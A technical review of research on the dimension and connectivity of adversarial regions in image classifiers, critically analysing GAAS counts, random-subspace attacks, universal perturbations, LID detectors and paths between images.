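The set of successful perturbations has, in the usual mathematical sense, as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. If the wrong label scores strictly higher than every other label on an adversarial image, all images in a small ball around it are also misclassified. For an image with 784 pixel values, we can choose 784 perturbations that lead into this ball and are linearly independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. These perturbations are nearly parallel, however, and GAAS counts only orthogonal ones. Its count therefore depends on the size of the misclassified region relative to its distance from the clean image.

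On a flat boundary, the count depends on only two lengths. If the boundary is at distance m, a perturbation of length ε crosses it when its component toward the boundary is at least m/ε. By the lemma, at most

k = (ε/m)²

orthogonal directions can do so. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the count, although neither the network nor the image has changed. The table shows the largest whole number of directions for a boundary at 1.64, the average distance in the boundary experiment.

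| Budget (L2 length) | Orthogonal directions across a flat boundary at 1.64 |
|---|---|
| 1.64 | 1 |
| 3.28 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 7 | 18 |
| 10 | 37 |

For a flat boundary at a distance of 1.64, the lemma allows at most 9 orthogonal directions within the budget of 5, while GAAS found 44. The distance comes from a deeper network than the source, so the two numbers needn't match. But about 25 directions fooled the target, which had the same design as that deeper network. The lemma limits any orthogonal set, whichever network it was built on, so 25 is too many for a flat boundary at 1.64.

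Averaging could account for a large part of the gap. The count depends on the inverse square of the distance to the boundary, so a few very close images can greatly raise the average count. If half the images were 0.54 from the boundary and half were 2.74, the mean distance would still be 1.64, but the counts would be 85 and 3, which average 44. Images with more than 200 directions would have to be within about 0.35 of a flat boundary. The published averages don't show whether the distances vary this much.

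The true distance may also be smaller than 1.64, because the group measured it along a single gradient direction, which may not point to the nearest error. Nine flat boundaries at the same distance, one for each wrong label, would allow up to nine times as many orthogonal directions as one boundary would. The count would also rise if the boundaries curved toward the image in the chosen directions.

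Another possible cause is that the perturbations were no longer orthogonal when they reached the network. Tramèr and colleagues clipped every altered pixel to the range from 0 to 1, which changes the direction of a perturbation. Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of vectors stayed exactly orthogonal after clipping, so they consider the published dimension counts ill-defined.

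A simple model shows how large the effect could be. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are fully black or fully white. If all of them were, clipping would allow each pixel to change only toward grey. If the pixel changes in two perturbations are independent normal draws, clipping then removes about half of the changes in each, and the rest all point toward grey. This shrinks the angle between the perturbations from 90 degrees to about 71. Scaled to unit length, any number of these clipped perturbations can have a component of 0.56 along one common direction, but at most three orthogonal unit vectors can.

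If moving toward grey raises the loss, clipping could inflate the count without limit. But clipping also shortens the perturbations, from 5 to about 3.5 in this model, which would make fewer of them succeed. It is unclear which effect was stronger. This problem doesn't affect the malware counts, because perturbations that change separate features stay orthogonal however the values are limited.

### A cone of directions

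In a linear model with two labels, errors cannot fill the whole span of the GAAS directions, although high success rates for random mixtures seem to show that they do. If a perturbation r lowers the correct label's score enough to cause an error, −r raises that score by the same amount and leaves the label correct. A draw that is as likely to produce −r as r can therefore succeed at most half the time.

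The expected rate is lower still. The GAAS span contains the whole gradient, and a random direction in a k-dimensional span typically has a component of 1/√k along the gradient. If GAAS has found as many directions as a flat boundary allows, a perturbation needs a component of at least about 1/√k to succeed, and only about 16% of symmetric draws have one that large. So a single flat boundary can't produce success rates of 80% and 99% with symmetric sampling.

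On a flat boundary, mixtures that only add the directions are guaranteed to succeed. Let the weights a₁, …, aₖ be zero or positive, with squares that add up to 1. The mixture then has length ε, like the original perturbations, and its component along the gradient, as a fraction of ε, is (a₁ + … + aₖ)/√k. The weights add up to at least 1, so this fraction is at least 1/√k, and the mixture is at least as effective as each original perturbation.

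Mixing the directions with positive weights usually makes them much more effective, because their components along the gradient add up while their other components partly cancel. If the weights are random (the absolute values of normal draws) and the number of directions k is large, a mixture of unit length has a component of about 0.8 along the gradient. A step of length 5 along such a mixture therefore moves the image about 4 toward the boundary, compared with only about 0.75 for a step of the same length along any one of 44 separate directions. Testing such mixtures is little harder for an attacker than taking a plain gradient step.

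Tramèr and colleagues do not say how they drew their samples. If they used positive weights, success rates near 99% would be unsurprising, as would the transfer rates of 89% and 63%, which are only slightly below those for single gradient steps on the same pairs (about 95% and 68%). If they sampled symmetrically, the result would be far more surprising, because it would mean that opposite perturbations usually both fool the network. This is possible with ten labels, since the two perturbations can lead to different wrong labels, but the success rates alone don't show that it happened.

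The group similarly claimed that, within the region where the network is exactly linear, every perturbation of the right length in the span is adversarial. Weighted averages of successful perturbations do remain adversarial in that region. But the span also contains the reverse of each successful perturbation, which makes the wrong label's score fall further behind the correct one, at least while the image stays within the linear region.

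In the follow-up, Tramèr and colleagues stopped using the word "subspace" because a subspace must contain the zero vector, which leaves the image unchanged and correctly labelled. They suggested that the successful perturbations may form a "cone" whose dimension varies with the budget ε, and interpreted the GAAS count as the dimension of one slice of it. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance m from the image, the cone contains every direction whose angle to the gradient has a cosine of at least m/ε. As the budget grows, the cone widens toward a half-space.

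Paiton and colleagues did sample symmetrically, using normally distributed weights, in subspaces they built with a different search. They looked for the boundary along each random direction and kept the result only if it was a valid image. On CIFAR-10, they found such a boundary along at least 40% of the directions for an ordinarily trained network, and at least 60% for one trained on adversarial examples. A single flat boundary would lie along at most 50% of the directions, so the second network must have had boundaries on both sides of some images.

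On MNIST, Paiton and colleagues found that only about 10% of the directions in six-dimensional subspaces reached a decision boundary within the valid pixel range for the ordinarily trained network. The figure for GAAS was 99%, but the comparison is loose because Tramèr and colleagues clipped invalid images, while Paiton and colleagues discarded them. Most of the MNIST errors that Paiton and colleagues found were in thin regions between the decision boundary and the limits of the pixel range. These regions are thin because the pixel limits cut them off, and the network's errors may continue beyond those limits.

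### Is a perturbation of length 5 small?

An error counts as an adversarial example only if the image's original label is still right. The GAAS budget allowed perturbations of length 5, 26% longer than the perturbation of 3.96 that changed a digit's true class in Goodfellow's 2016 lecture. An attacker with that budget could therefore turn some digits into other digits, and a network that gave the new digit's label would be correct.

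Some changes within the budget of 5 can alter an image's correct label, but the GAAS perturbations may not have done so, because the effect of a change also depends on its direction. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues moved 3s and 7s by a length of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. They describe the correct labels as still obvious, despite a faint "ghost" digit in some images. They report no test of whether people could still read the GAAS images.

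A smaller budget would have given fewer directions. If the counts followed the flat-boundary rule, reducing the budget to 3.96 would cut them by 37%, from 44 to about 28 on the source network and from 25 to about 16 for the shared directions. With a budget of 1.64, the average distance to the boundary, the rule would leave one direction.

### Counts at other budgets

GAAS originally worked only with the L2 norm. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues extended it to the max norm. They started from the sign pattern that FGSM uses and reversed it on selected pixels, so that the resulting patterns were orthogonal. For four directions, they can divide the pixels into four equal groups and reverse a different group each time:

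(−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1), (1, 1, 1, −1)

Any two of these patterns agree on two groups and disagree on two, so they are orthogonal. Each matches the gradient's sign on three quarters of the pixels. Larger tables of +1s and −1s, called regular Hadamard matrices, give 16, 36, 64 or 100 orthogonal directions. With 100, each pattern matches the gradient's sign on only 55% of the pixels and raises the loss about a tenth as much as FGSM does. Here too, if the loss is linear, doubling ε quadruples the number of directions that can succeed.

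They applied this version to 500 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs, with budgets of 4, 10 and 16 grey levels and a limit of 100 directions per image. A normally trained Inception v3 network had more than 50 adversarial directions for 30% of the photographs. Patterns that agreed with the gradient's sign on fewer than 60% of the pixels therefore often fooled the network.

In an Inception network trained on single-step adversarial examples, GAAS with budgets of 10 or more found no adversarial direction for about 80% of the photographs, but at least 90 directions for most of the others. GAAS can miss adversarial examples near a photograph because it relies on the network's gradient, which training had made a poor guide to the network's errors. This effect is called gradient masking. A single-step attack with a budget of 16 that took a small random step before computing the gradient raised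 the network's error rate from 22% on clean images to 64.8%, so at least 55% of the correctly labelled images must have become errors. If the two samples of photographs were similar, about a third or more of the images had an adversarial example that GAAS could not find. A low GAAS count is therefore weak evidence that errors are rare around an image.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) used GAAS to compare ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify an image together. Ensembles trained so that their members' gradients pointed in different directions had fewer orthogonal adversarial directions than ordinary ones, and the paper concludes that the training reduced the dimension of the adversarial subspace. But gradients that point in different directions partly cancel in the ensemble's combined loss, and by the lemma a smaller gradient is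 enough to reduce the count. The training may therefore have moved the boundary farther away without changing its shape.

Paiton and colleagues avoided both clipping and the dependence on one gradient. Their optimiser looked for the shortest perturbation that caused an error, then for the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The table shows the share of correctly labelled images on which the first five directions fooled an ordinarily trained MNIST network, at three perturbation lengths.

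| Length of perturbation | 1st direction | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 81% | 51% | 27% | 15% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 96% | 85% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 98% |

Doubling the perturbation length from 2 to 4 raised the fifth direction's success rate from 15% to 85%, so here too the number of directions is hard to interpret without a stated length limit. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits, even when only the pixel range limited the perturbation length. GAAS found an average of 44 on its source network at length 5. The networks and search methods differ, but the lower number suggests that requiring strict orthogonality and valid pixels considerably reduces the count on MNIST.

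On CIFAR-10, the same search found 50 orthogonal directions for each of 100 test images, and stopped at 50 only because the researchers had set that limit. For an ordinarily trained network, even the perturbation in the fiftieth direction was hard to notice, so the concern about the GAAS budget hardly applies. After training on adversarial examples, the perturbations had to be much longer to fool the network. A perturbation of length 0.5 in the tenth direction fooled the ordinary network on all 100 images but the adversarially trained one on only 4.

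These results are stronger evidence of breadth than the GAAS count, because the search takes the most effective direction first. On a single flat boundary, it should find one direction and then almost nothing. The pixel limits can leave a little of the gradient for later directions, but the lemma still limits their number. For at least 43 of the 100 images, the nearest error the search found was more than 0.1 away, yet the tenth direction reached an error within 0.25. At most six orthogonal directions of length 0.25 can reach a flat boundary 0.1 away. Unless the optimiser missed much closer errors, the boundaries around these images must bend toward them in some directions, or several boundaries must be close by.

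## What do other measures of dimension say?

GAAS counts perpendicular directions at one image, but researchers have also used "dimension" for different quantities. Some asked how large a random subspace must be to contain a small adversarial perturbation. Others studied how much the adversarial directions of different images overlap, how an adversarial image's distances to ordinary images are distributed, or how widely the inputs with one label are spread. The reported dimensions range from a few to more than 100,000, mostly because the studies measured different things.

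### Searching inside a random subspace

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied what they called semi-random noise, where an attacker picks the most damaging perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace. A one-dimensional subspace gives ordinary random noise along a line, and the full space gives an unrestricted attack.

A flat boundary makes the intermediate cases easy to calculate. Let n be the number of pixel values, m the number of dimensions in the subspace, and r the image's distance to the boundary. As before, u is the vector of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. A random plane contains on average 2/n of u's squared length, and a random subspace with m dimensions contains m/n, so the part of u inside it has a length of about √(m/n). The best the attacker can do is to follow that part, which gives

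smallest perturbation in the subspace ≈ r√(n/m)

An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker's.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four networks, with 1,000 images per network and a new random subspace for each image. They divided the smallest perturbation found in the subspace by the smallest one found without restriction, then by √(n/m). A result of 1 means the formula is exact. The table gives the average and standard deviation for three subspace sizes.

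| Network | 1/4 of the dimensions | 1/36 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

Even a perfectly flat boundary would produce a wide spread for MNIST, with an average of about 1.1 and a standard deviation of about a third. One hundredth of 784 dimensions is about 8, and random subspaces that small differ considerably in how much of u they contain. The spread is therefore not evidence of irregular boundaries.

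These results are hard to reconcile with narrow pockets. Suppose the nearest error lies in a round pocket whose centre is at distance R from the image. A random subspace with a quarter of the dimensions typically passes the centre at a distance of 0.87R, and one with a hundredth of them at 0.995R. Either subspace would miss the pocket unless the pocket's radius was nearly as large as R. The search might still find another pocket farther away, but there would then be no reason for the perturbation found in a quarter of the dimensions to be twice as long as the unrestricted one on image after image. For the two ImageNet networks, it was twice as long to within about 1%.

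The group also proved a version of the formula for curved boundaries, under a strict condition. The radius of curvature must be at least 5n/m times the distance to the boundary, which is 500 times for a subspace with 1% of the dimensions. They plotted the boundary in planes containing the adversarial direction and a random one, and found it nearly flat except where the boundaries of two classes meet. They did not measure whether their networks satisfy the condition.

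The MNIST result also casts doubt on the much stronger curvature that Cao and Gong's voting experiment seemed to imply, where the radius of curvature was only about 12 times the distance from the image to the boundary. If the boundary curved away from the image that much in every direction, a perturbation restricted to a quarter of the dimensions would have to be about 17% longer than the formula predicts, but LeNet's perturbations were not longer than predicted. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the networks differ and a search can look for directions in which the boundary bends toward the image. Still, the limits on pixel values, which shift noisy digits toward grey, may explain more of the voting result than curvature does.

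Not every perturbation in these tests was small. If a digit is about 1.6 from the boundary, an attack restricted to 1% of the dimensions has a length of about 16, over half the longest diagonal of the MNIST input space. Perturbations of photographs can be smaller relative to the input space. Fawzi and colleagues fooled VGG-F into labelling a cauliflower an artichoke with a perturbation from a random ten-dimensional subspace, which was far less visible than random noise that had the same effect. They also built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The subspace had one dimension for every 228 pixel values, and the altered image looked the same as the original but received the label "pineapple".

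### Trading dimensions for a larger budget

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, fixed the length of the perturbation and measured how often an attack succeeds. They ran PGD inside random subspaces of the input space, using a small network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In some subspaces the attack could change only a randomly chosen set of pixel values, and others were spanned by random perpendicular directions.

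For each network, the curves of success rate against budget ε had nearly the same shape for all subspace sizes. The group could lay them on top of one another by plotting success against a single quantity:

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here p specifies the norm that limits the perturbation. For the L2 norm, p and q are both 2, so the exponent is 1/2 and the rule agrees with the formula of Fawzi and colleagues. For the max norm, p is infinite and q is 1, so the exponent is 1. (An equation in the paper's introduction has the exponent's sign reversed, but the abstract and the derivation give the rule correctly.)

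An ImageNet photograph with 150,528 pixel values illustrates the difference. The table shows how much larger a restricted attack's budget must be to match the success rate of an unrestricted attack.

| Values the attacker may change | L2 budget | Max-norm budget |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 1 | 1 |
| 15,053 (10%) | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 times | 100 times |

The last two columns describe the same trade-off in different units. Changing every value by one grey level gives an L2 length of √150,528, or about 388. Changing 1,505 values by 100 grey levels gives about 3,880, ten times as long.

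Both exponents can be derived from a linear classifier with weights w. Under the max norm, each available pixel contributes ε|wᵢ| to the change in the score, so 1% of the pixels contribute about 1% of the total. Under the L2 norm, the attacker can put the perturbation's full length ε into the available pixels. The score then changes by ε times the length of w restricted to those pixels, which is about a tenth of w's full length.

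Godfrey and colleagues counted every wrong label as a success, including labels that were wrong before the attack. Their ResNet-50 labelled 72.84% of validation images correctly, so the attack's measured success rate starts at about 27% with no perturbation. With some standard settings, PGD's steps were too small to reach the maximum allowed perturbation, so the group had to enlarge them before comparing subspaces. The rule held less well for p = 1, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. An attacker can then do best by putting the entire change into the most influential pixel, which a random subset may not include.

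### Directions that many images share

An attacker who can choose the subspace does much better than chance. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reports single perturbations that change a network's label for most photographs. The algorithm takes one image at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't change the image's label, it adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the result if it exceeds the length limit. With a limit of 10 grey levels per pixel value, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of validation images on six ImageNet networks.

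To find out why one perturbation works on so many images, the group studied the boundaries of CaffeNet, one of the six networks. An image's smallest adversarial perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows which way the boundary faces there. The group scaled these perturbations to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. Each squared singular value of the matrix is the part of the columns' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the boundaries around different images faced in unrelated directions, the singular values would decrease slowly from largest to smallest. For a two-class linear classifier, where all images share one flat boundary, only one singular value would be above zero.

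CaffeNet's singular values fell much faster than those of random vectors, so the boundaries around different photographs face in partly similar directions. To test this on other images, the group drew a random perturbation with an L2 length of 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors. It changed nearly 38% of the labels. A random perturbation of the same length drawn from the whole space changed 10%, and the universal perturbation changed 85%.

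If the boundary is flat, the share can't exceed half, as with symmetric draws from the GAAS span, so 38% is high. According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a random perturbation must be about 20,000 long to change most images' labels, which corresponds to a boundary about 50 away. On the same assumption of flatness, a random step from the whole space typically moves an image only about 5 toward the boundary or away from it. If the 100-dimensional span contained the whole of u, a random step within it would typically move the image 200, and about 40% of such steps would cross the boundary. The span therefore probably contains much of u for a typical photograph, though this estimate ignores how distance to the boundary varies between images.

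The group chose the number 100 and did not measure it as a dimension. They say only that a subspace of low dimension seems to contain most of the directions. Universal perturbations can also point in very different directions. The group made five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the training images, and these were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cosines of at most 0.1. Their length helps them succeed in different directions, since 2,000 is about 40 times the distance to the boundary. By the lemma behind GAAS, a flat boundary that close allows perturbations of this length to succeed in about 1,500 perpendicular directions at each image.

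Very few images are enough to find a shared direction. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) computed perturbations from the singular vectors of a network's layers and reached a fooling rate of 56% using 16 images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) repeated the matrix test on MNIST. Random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors fooled a network on 36% of images on average, compared with 1.7% for a network trained on adversarial examples. The second network's singular values fell more slowly, so its images shared fewer directions. But training on adversarial examples also moves the boundary farther from the images, which alone would lower the rate.

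Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, analyze how useful a given subspace is to an attacker. They consider two-class models and call a subspace adversarially viable if it contains at least a fraction α of the gradient's length for all but a share δ of the images. To find such a subspace, they take the gradient direction at each image and compute the k mutually perpendicular directions that together contain the largest average share, s, of its squared length.

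The guarantee for this subspace takes two steps. The squared length left outside it averages 1 − s. An image on which the subspace contains less than α of the gradient's length has more than 1 − α² left outside, so the share of such images is at most

δ = (1 − s) / (1 − α²)

If s is 0.9, for example, at least 87% of images have half or more of their gradient's length in the subspace. A random subspace would need about a quarter of all dimensions to contain that much, which is 37,632 dimensions for an ImageNet photograph. For smooth enough models, Dohmatob and colleagues use viability to derive a lower bound on the share of images that an attack fools. The bound also depends on how far the images are from the boundary, so a well-aligned subspace does not guarantee a high share by itself.

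The same paper proves that if a class's region is bounded and its inputs fill the region evenly, a single random perturbation √n times shorter than a typical input moves nearly every input out of the region. This happens because, in many dimensions, most of the region's volume is close to its edge. Natural images don't meet these conditions. An average ImageNet photograph has a length of about 50,000, so if they did, a random perturbation of length about 130 would change nearly every label, but random perturbations of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels.

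### Distances to ordinary images

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured dimension from the distances between data points. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of a point x. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at x is the limit of

r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero. If the data fill an m-dimensional sheet evenly around x, F(r) is proportional to rᵐ and the LID is m. In practice, researchers estimate it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between x and its k nearest neighbours:

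LID ≈ −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]

The LID estimate is high when all the neighbours are almost equally far away. For example, if a point on a flat sheet has four neighbours on the sheet at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives a LID of 1.7. If the point moves 10 units straight off the sheet, the distances become 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77, and the estimate rises to 25.8. The calculation uses no classifier or decision boundary, so a high value can simply mean that a point lies away from the data.

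Ma and colleagues argued that the LID of an adversarial example is, in theory, the dimension of the adversarial region around it, but they estimated it from distances to ordinary images, generally the 20 nearest in a random batch of 100. They measured these distances both between the images themselves and between the network's activations at each layer. On CIFAR-10, the LID of adversarial examples became distinguishable from that of ordinary and noisy images only in the later, fully connected layers, and the difference was largest in the final softmax layer. That layer's ten probabilities add up to one, so its outputs have at most nine dimensions, and a high LID there can't be the dimension of a region in a space of 3,072 pixel values.

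The measure worked well at first as a detector of adversarial images. Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the LID values from all layers and measured how often it ranked a random adversarial image above a random ordinary or noisy one. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, it did so 99.2% of the time on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, then varied the attack's confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the others. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of minimal Carlini-Wagner examples but only 40% at the highest setting, even after training on examples made with that setting. Training on a mixture of settings lowered the detection rate to below 45% for every attack. The detector caught only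 43% to 65% of even the minimal examples from an attack that also limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

A region's dimension does not change when an image moves deeper into it, so the fall from 89% to 40% is another sign that the detector responds to something other than the region's dimension. The activations of high-confidence examples may resemble those of ordinary images in the wrong class, which would bring their LID closer to normal.

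Lu and colleagues also tested examples made on another network. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught only 1% of the minimal Carlini-Wagner examples, but the target network still labelled 96% of them correctly, so there was little to detect. The MNIST results are more informative because the examples did fool the target. With the attack that limits absolute changes, at its highest confidence setting, the target labelled less than 2% of the examples correctly, and the detector caught only about 31% of them.

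### How much of the input space does one class fill?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how many dimensions a class occupies in the whole input space. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) had already studied the effective dimension of such high-confidence sets.

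To draw samples from the set, Salvatore and colleagues start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability, keeping pixels in their valid range, until the probability passes 0.9. They then compute the variance λⱼ of the samples along each of their principal axes and combine these into the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally along ten axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10.

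| Inputs | Pixel values | Participation ratio for one class |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | About 10 |
| Inputs an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepts | 3,072 | About 3,060 |
| Inputs the most robust CIFAR-10 networks accept | 3,072 | About 250 |
| Natural ImageNet images | 150,528 | About 20 |
| Inputs an ordinary ImageNet network accepts | 150,528 | Over 130,000 |

For CLIP, the group required high similarity between an image and a text description, and found a ratio above 135,000. A string of meaningless letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom", and the sampled images for both looked like noise.

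The group proposes that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of the input space that every image is close to every class. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, those with a lower participation ratio were more accurate under attack and had a greater distance from noise to the class. Starting the search from natural images gave slightly shorter distances but the same pattern. For a few classes of the most robust networks, with ratios of 80 to 140, the samples were recognisable as deer, dogs and horses.

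The sampling method may account for much of the figure for ordinary networks. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident enough. For the networks with the highest ratios, the squared distance from the starting noise to the sample was close to zero, whereas the noise images have an average squared distance of 256 from the centre of the input space. The samples are therefore still mostly the noise they started from. The threshold of 0.9 is also harder to reach for robust networks, which give correctly labelled test images a probability of only 60% to 70%. The search therefore has to change the noise much more for these networks, which by itself could lower the ratio.

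A high participation ratio can't rule out pockets either, because it measures how widely points are spread, not how much space surrounds each one. For example, raising or lowering each pixel value of a uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image, one at a time and by the same small amount, gives 6,144 isolated points with a participation ratio of exactly 3,072. A low ratio also doesn't mean that a class has few dimensions in the usual sense. Because a network's probabilities change continuously, the set of images it accepts as members of a class has 3,072 dimensions unless the set is empty, whether or not the network is robust.

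Salvatore and colleagues also estimated dimension from the ratio between each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. This gave at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. The method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it, so the group treats 500 as a lower bound. That bound is compatible with both the 3,060 from the participation ratio and the full 3,072.

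### One flat boundary, five different dimensions

Each measure gives a different number even for the simplest classifier, such as a linear one with two labels and 784 pixel values, tested on an image at a distance of 1.64 from its flat boundary with an L2 budget of 5.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the error region | 784 |
| Participation ratio of all valid inputs with one label, if the boundary passes through the centre of the input space | Between 783 and 784 |
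| Dimensions a random subspace needs to contain a successful perturbation | About 84 |
| Perpendicular directions that succeed separately, as GAAS counts them | 9 |
| Dimensions that the boundary directions of all images share | 1 |

LID has no row because it depends on where the training images are, and the boundary doesn't determine that.

For a flat boundary, the GAAS count and the size of the random subspace measure the same thing. Before rounding, the count is (ε/r)² and the subspace needs n(r/ε)² dimensions, so their product is always n. If the boundary were half as far away, the count would rise from 9 to 37 and the subspace would shrink from 84 dimensions to 21, and both changes would mean that errors are easier to reach.

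If the classifier erred only in a layer 0.01 thick just beyond the boundary and labeled everything farther out correctly, the smallest perturbations, the size of the random subspace and the single shared direction would stay the same. The participation ratio of the inputs in the layer would still be about 783. The experiments of Fawzi and colleagues therefore show that the boundary extends widely sideways, but not how deep the errors go behind it. GAAS would detect the change, because steps of length 5 along its directions would overshoot the layer and land where there are no errors. Line scans past the boundary and noise added to an adversarial image would also reveal it.

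## Is the misclassified space one connected region or many small ones?

The region around an adversarial image can be thick and extend in hundreds of dimensions, yet be disconnected from all other regions with the same label. Researchers test for connection by looking for a path between two points along which the label never changes.

When an attack makes a network label a photograph of a dog "puma", the altered photograph joins the set of all inputs with that label, which also contains photographs of real pumas. Most researchers have tested whether this whole set is connected. They can't easily test the errors alone, because most inputs between two images have no true label. A path within the set from the altered photograph to one of a real puma would still show that the altered photograph is not in an isolated region.

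### Paths between images with the same label

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, searched for paths between two images with the same label along which the label never changes. Their algorithm starts with the midpoint of the straight line between the images. If the midpoint has a different label, the algorithm makes the smallest change it can find that restores the original label. It then checks closely spaced points on the two segments that join this point to the images. If any of them has a different label, it repeats the procedure on each half, so the final path is a chain of straight segments.

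The group tested CaffeNet on three kinds of image pairs, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. The first kind paired two photographs with the same predicted label. The second paired a photograph with an adversarial image that a targeted attack had moved into the photograph's class. The third paired a photograph with random noise that the group had altered in the same way. The search found a path for every pair. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018), reports similar results for three other networks.

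On average, the paths had ten intermediate points and were only 0.01% longer than the straight line. A path with so little extra length can stray from the line by at most 0.7% of the distance between its ends. Many points on the line also keep the label. On three ImageNet networks, a random mixture of two photographs from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time. Mixtures of five or more photographs usually left it, so the regions, though connected, are far from convex.

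A successful path shows that its two ends lie in the same piece, provided the label does not change between the checked points. The 2017 version says that a continuous path "always exists", while the 2018 version says only that the evidence "hints" at one. Neighbouring checks were separated by one ten-thousandth of the distance between the two images. Two photographs that differ by about 90 grey levels per pixel value are roughly 35,000 apart in L2 norm, so the checks would be 3.5 apart. CaffeNet's boundary is about 50 from a typical photograph by the earlier estimate, so this spacing would detect most barriers on that scale, but a much thinner barrier could fall between two checks.

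The algorithm has no step that reports failure. If a thick barrier separated two images, the algorithm would keep halving the path forever, and stopping it would not prove that the images were in separate regions.

The 1,000 successes of each kind also limit how many separate pieces the sampled points can occupy. If the pairs are a random sample, the true success rate is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, so one piece must contain nearly all the sampled points of a typical class. The test could not detect pieces that neither the photographs nor the attacks reach.

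### How the boundary bends near an image

Fawzi and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two networks, LeNet and NiN. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point and calculated the curvature in a direction v along the boundary:

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

Here F is the difference between the two competing class scores, and H is the matrix of F's second derivatives. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few.

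On average, the boundary bent away from the clean image and around the error region, as Paiton and colleagues later found too. (The 2017 text and one of its tables give this curvature opposite signs, but the group's method for detecting attacks makes the direction clear.) The average curvature had one sign for 94% to 97% of clean images and the opposite sign for 93% to 96% of slightly perturbed ones. This reversal is expected, because a surface that bends away from points on one side bends toward points on the other. The group used it to detect small perturbations on GoogLeNet with over 95% accuracy, but accuracy fell for larger perturbations.

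The curved directions help explain why paths between images can be nearly straight. The group combined the most curved directions from 100 training images into a subspace of 200 shared directions. The component of an adversarial perturbation in this subspace was 64% as long as the whole perturbation on LeNet and 60% on NiN. The figure was 25% for random noise and only about 10% for the difference between two images. A path from one image to another therefore moves little along the directions to which the network is most sensitive.

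### Straight lines to adversarial images

A straight line between two images of the same class is less likely to stay in that class when one end is adversarial. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 5,000 pairs of real photographs with 5,000 pairs of a real photograph and an adversarial one, all on GoogLeNet. At the worst point on the line between two real photographs, the median loss was 1.79, or a probability of 17% for the shared class. With an adversarial image at one end, the median loss was 5.99, or a probability of 0.25%, so a typical line must have left the class.

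The group could still find a path between two images when the direct line failed. In one example, they altered a photograph of a revolver until the network labelled it a golf ball, then drew a line from it to a real golf ball image. Adjusting the worst point on the line left further barriers, which they removed by repeating the adjustment on each segment. They required a loss below 0.001, equivalent to a probability above 99.9%, which is stricter than requiring only that the label stay the same. They found such paths in every case they tried, but they ran the full procedure on far fewer pairs than Fawzi and colleagues did.

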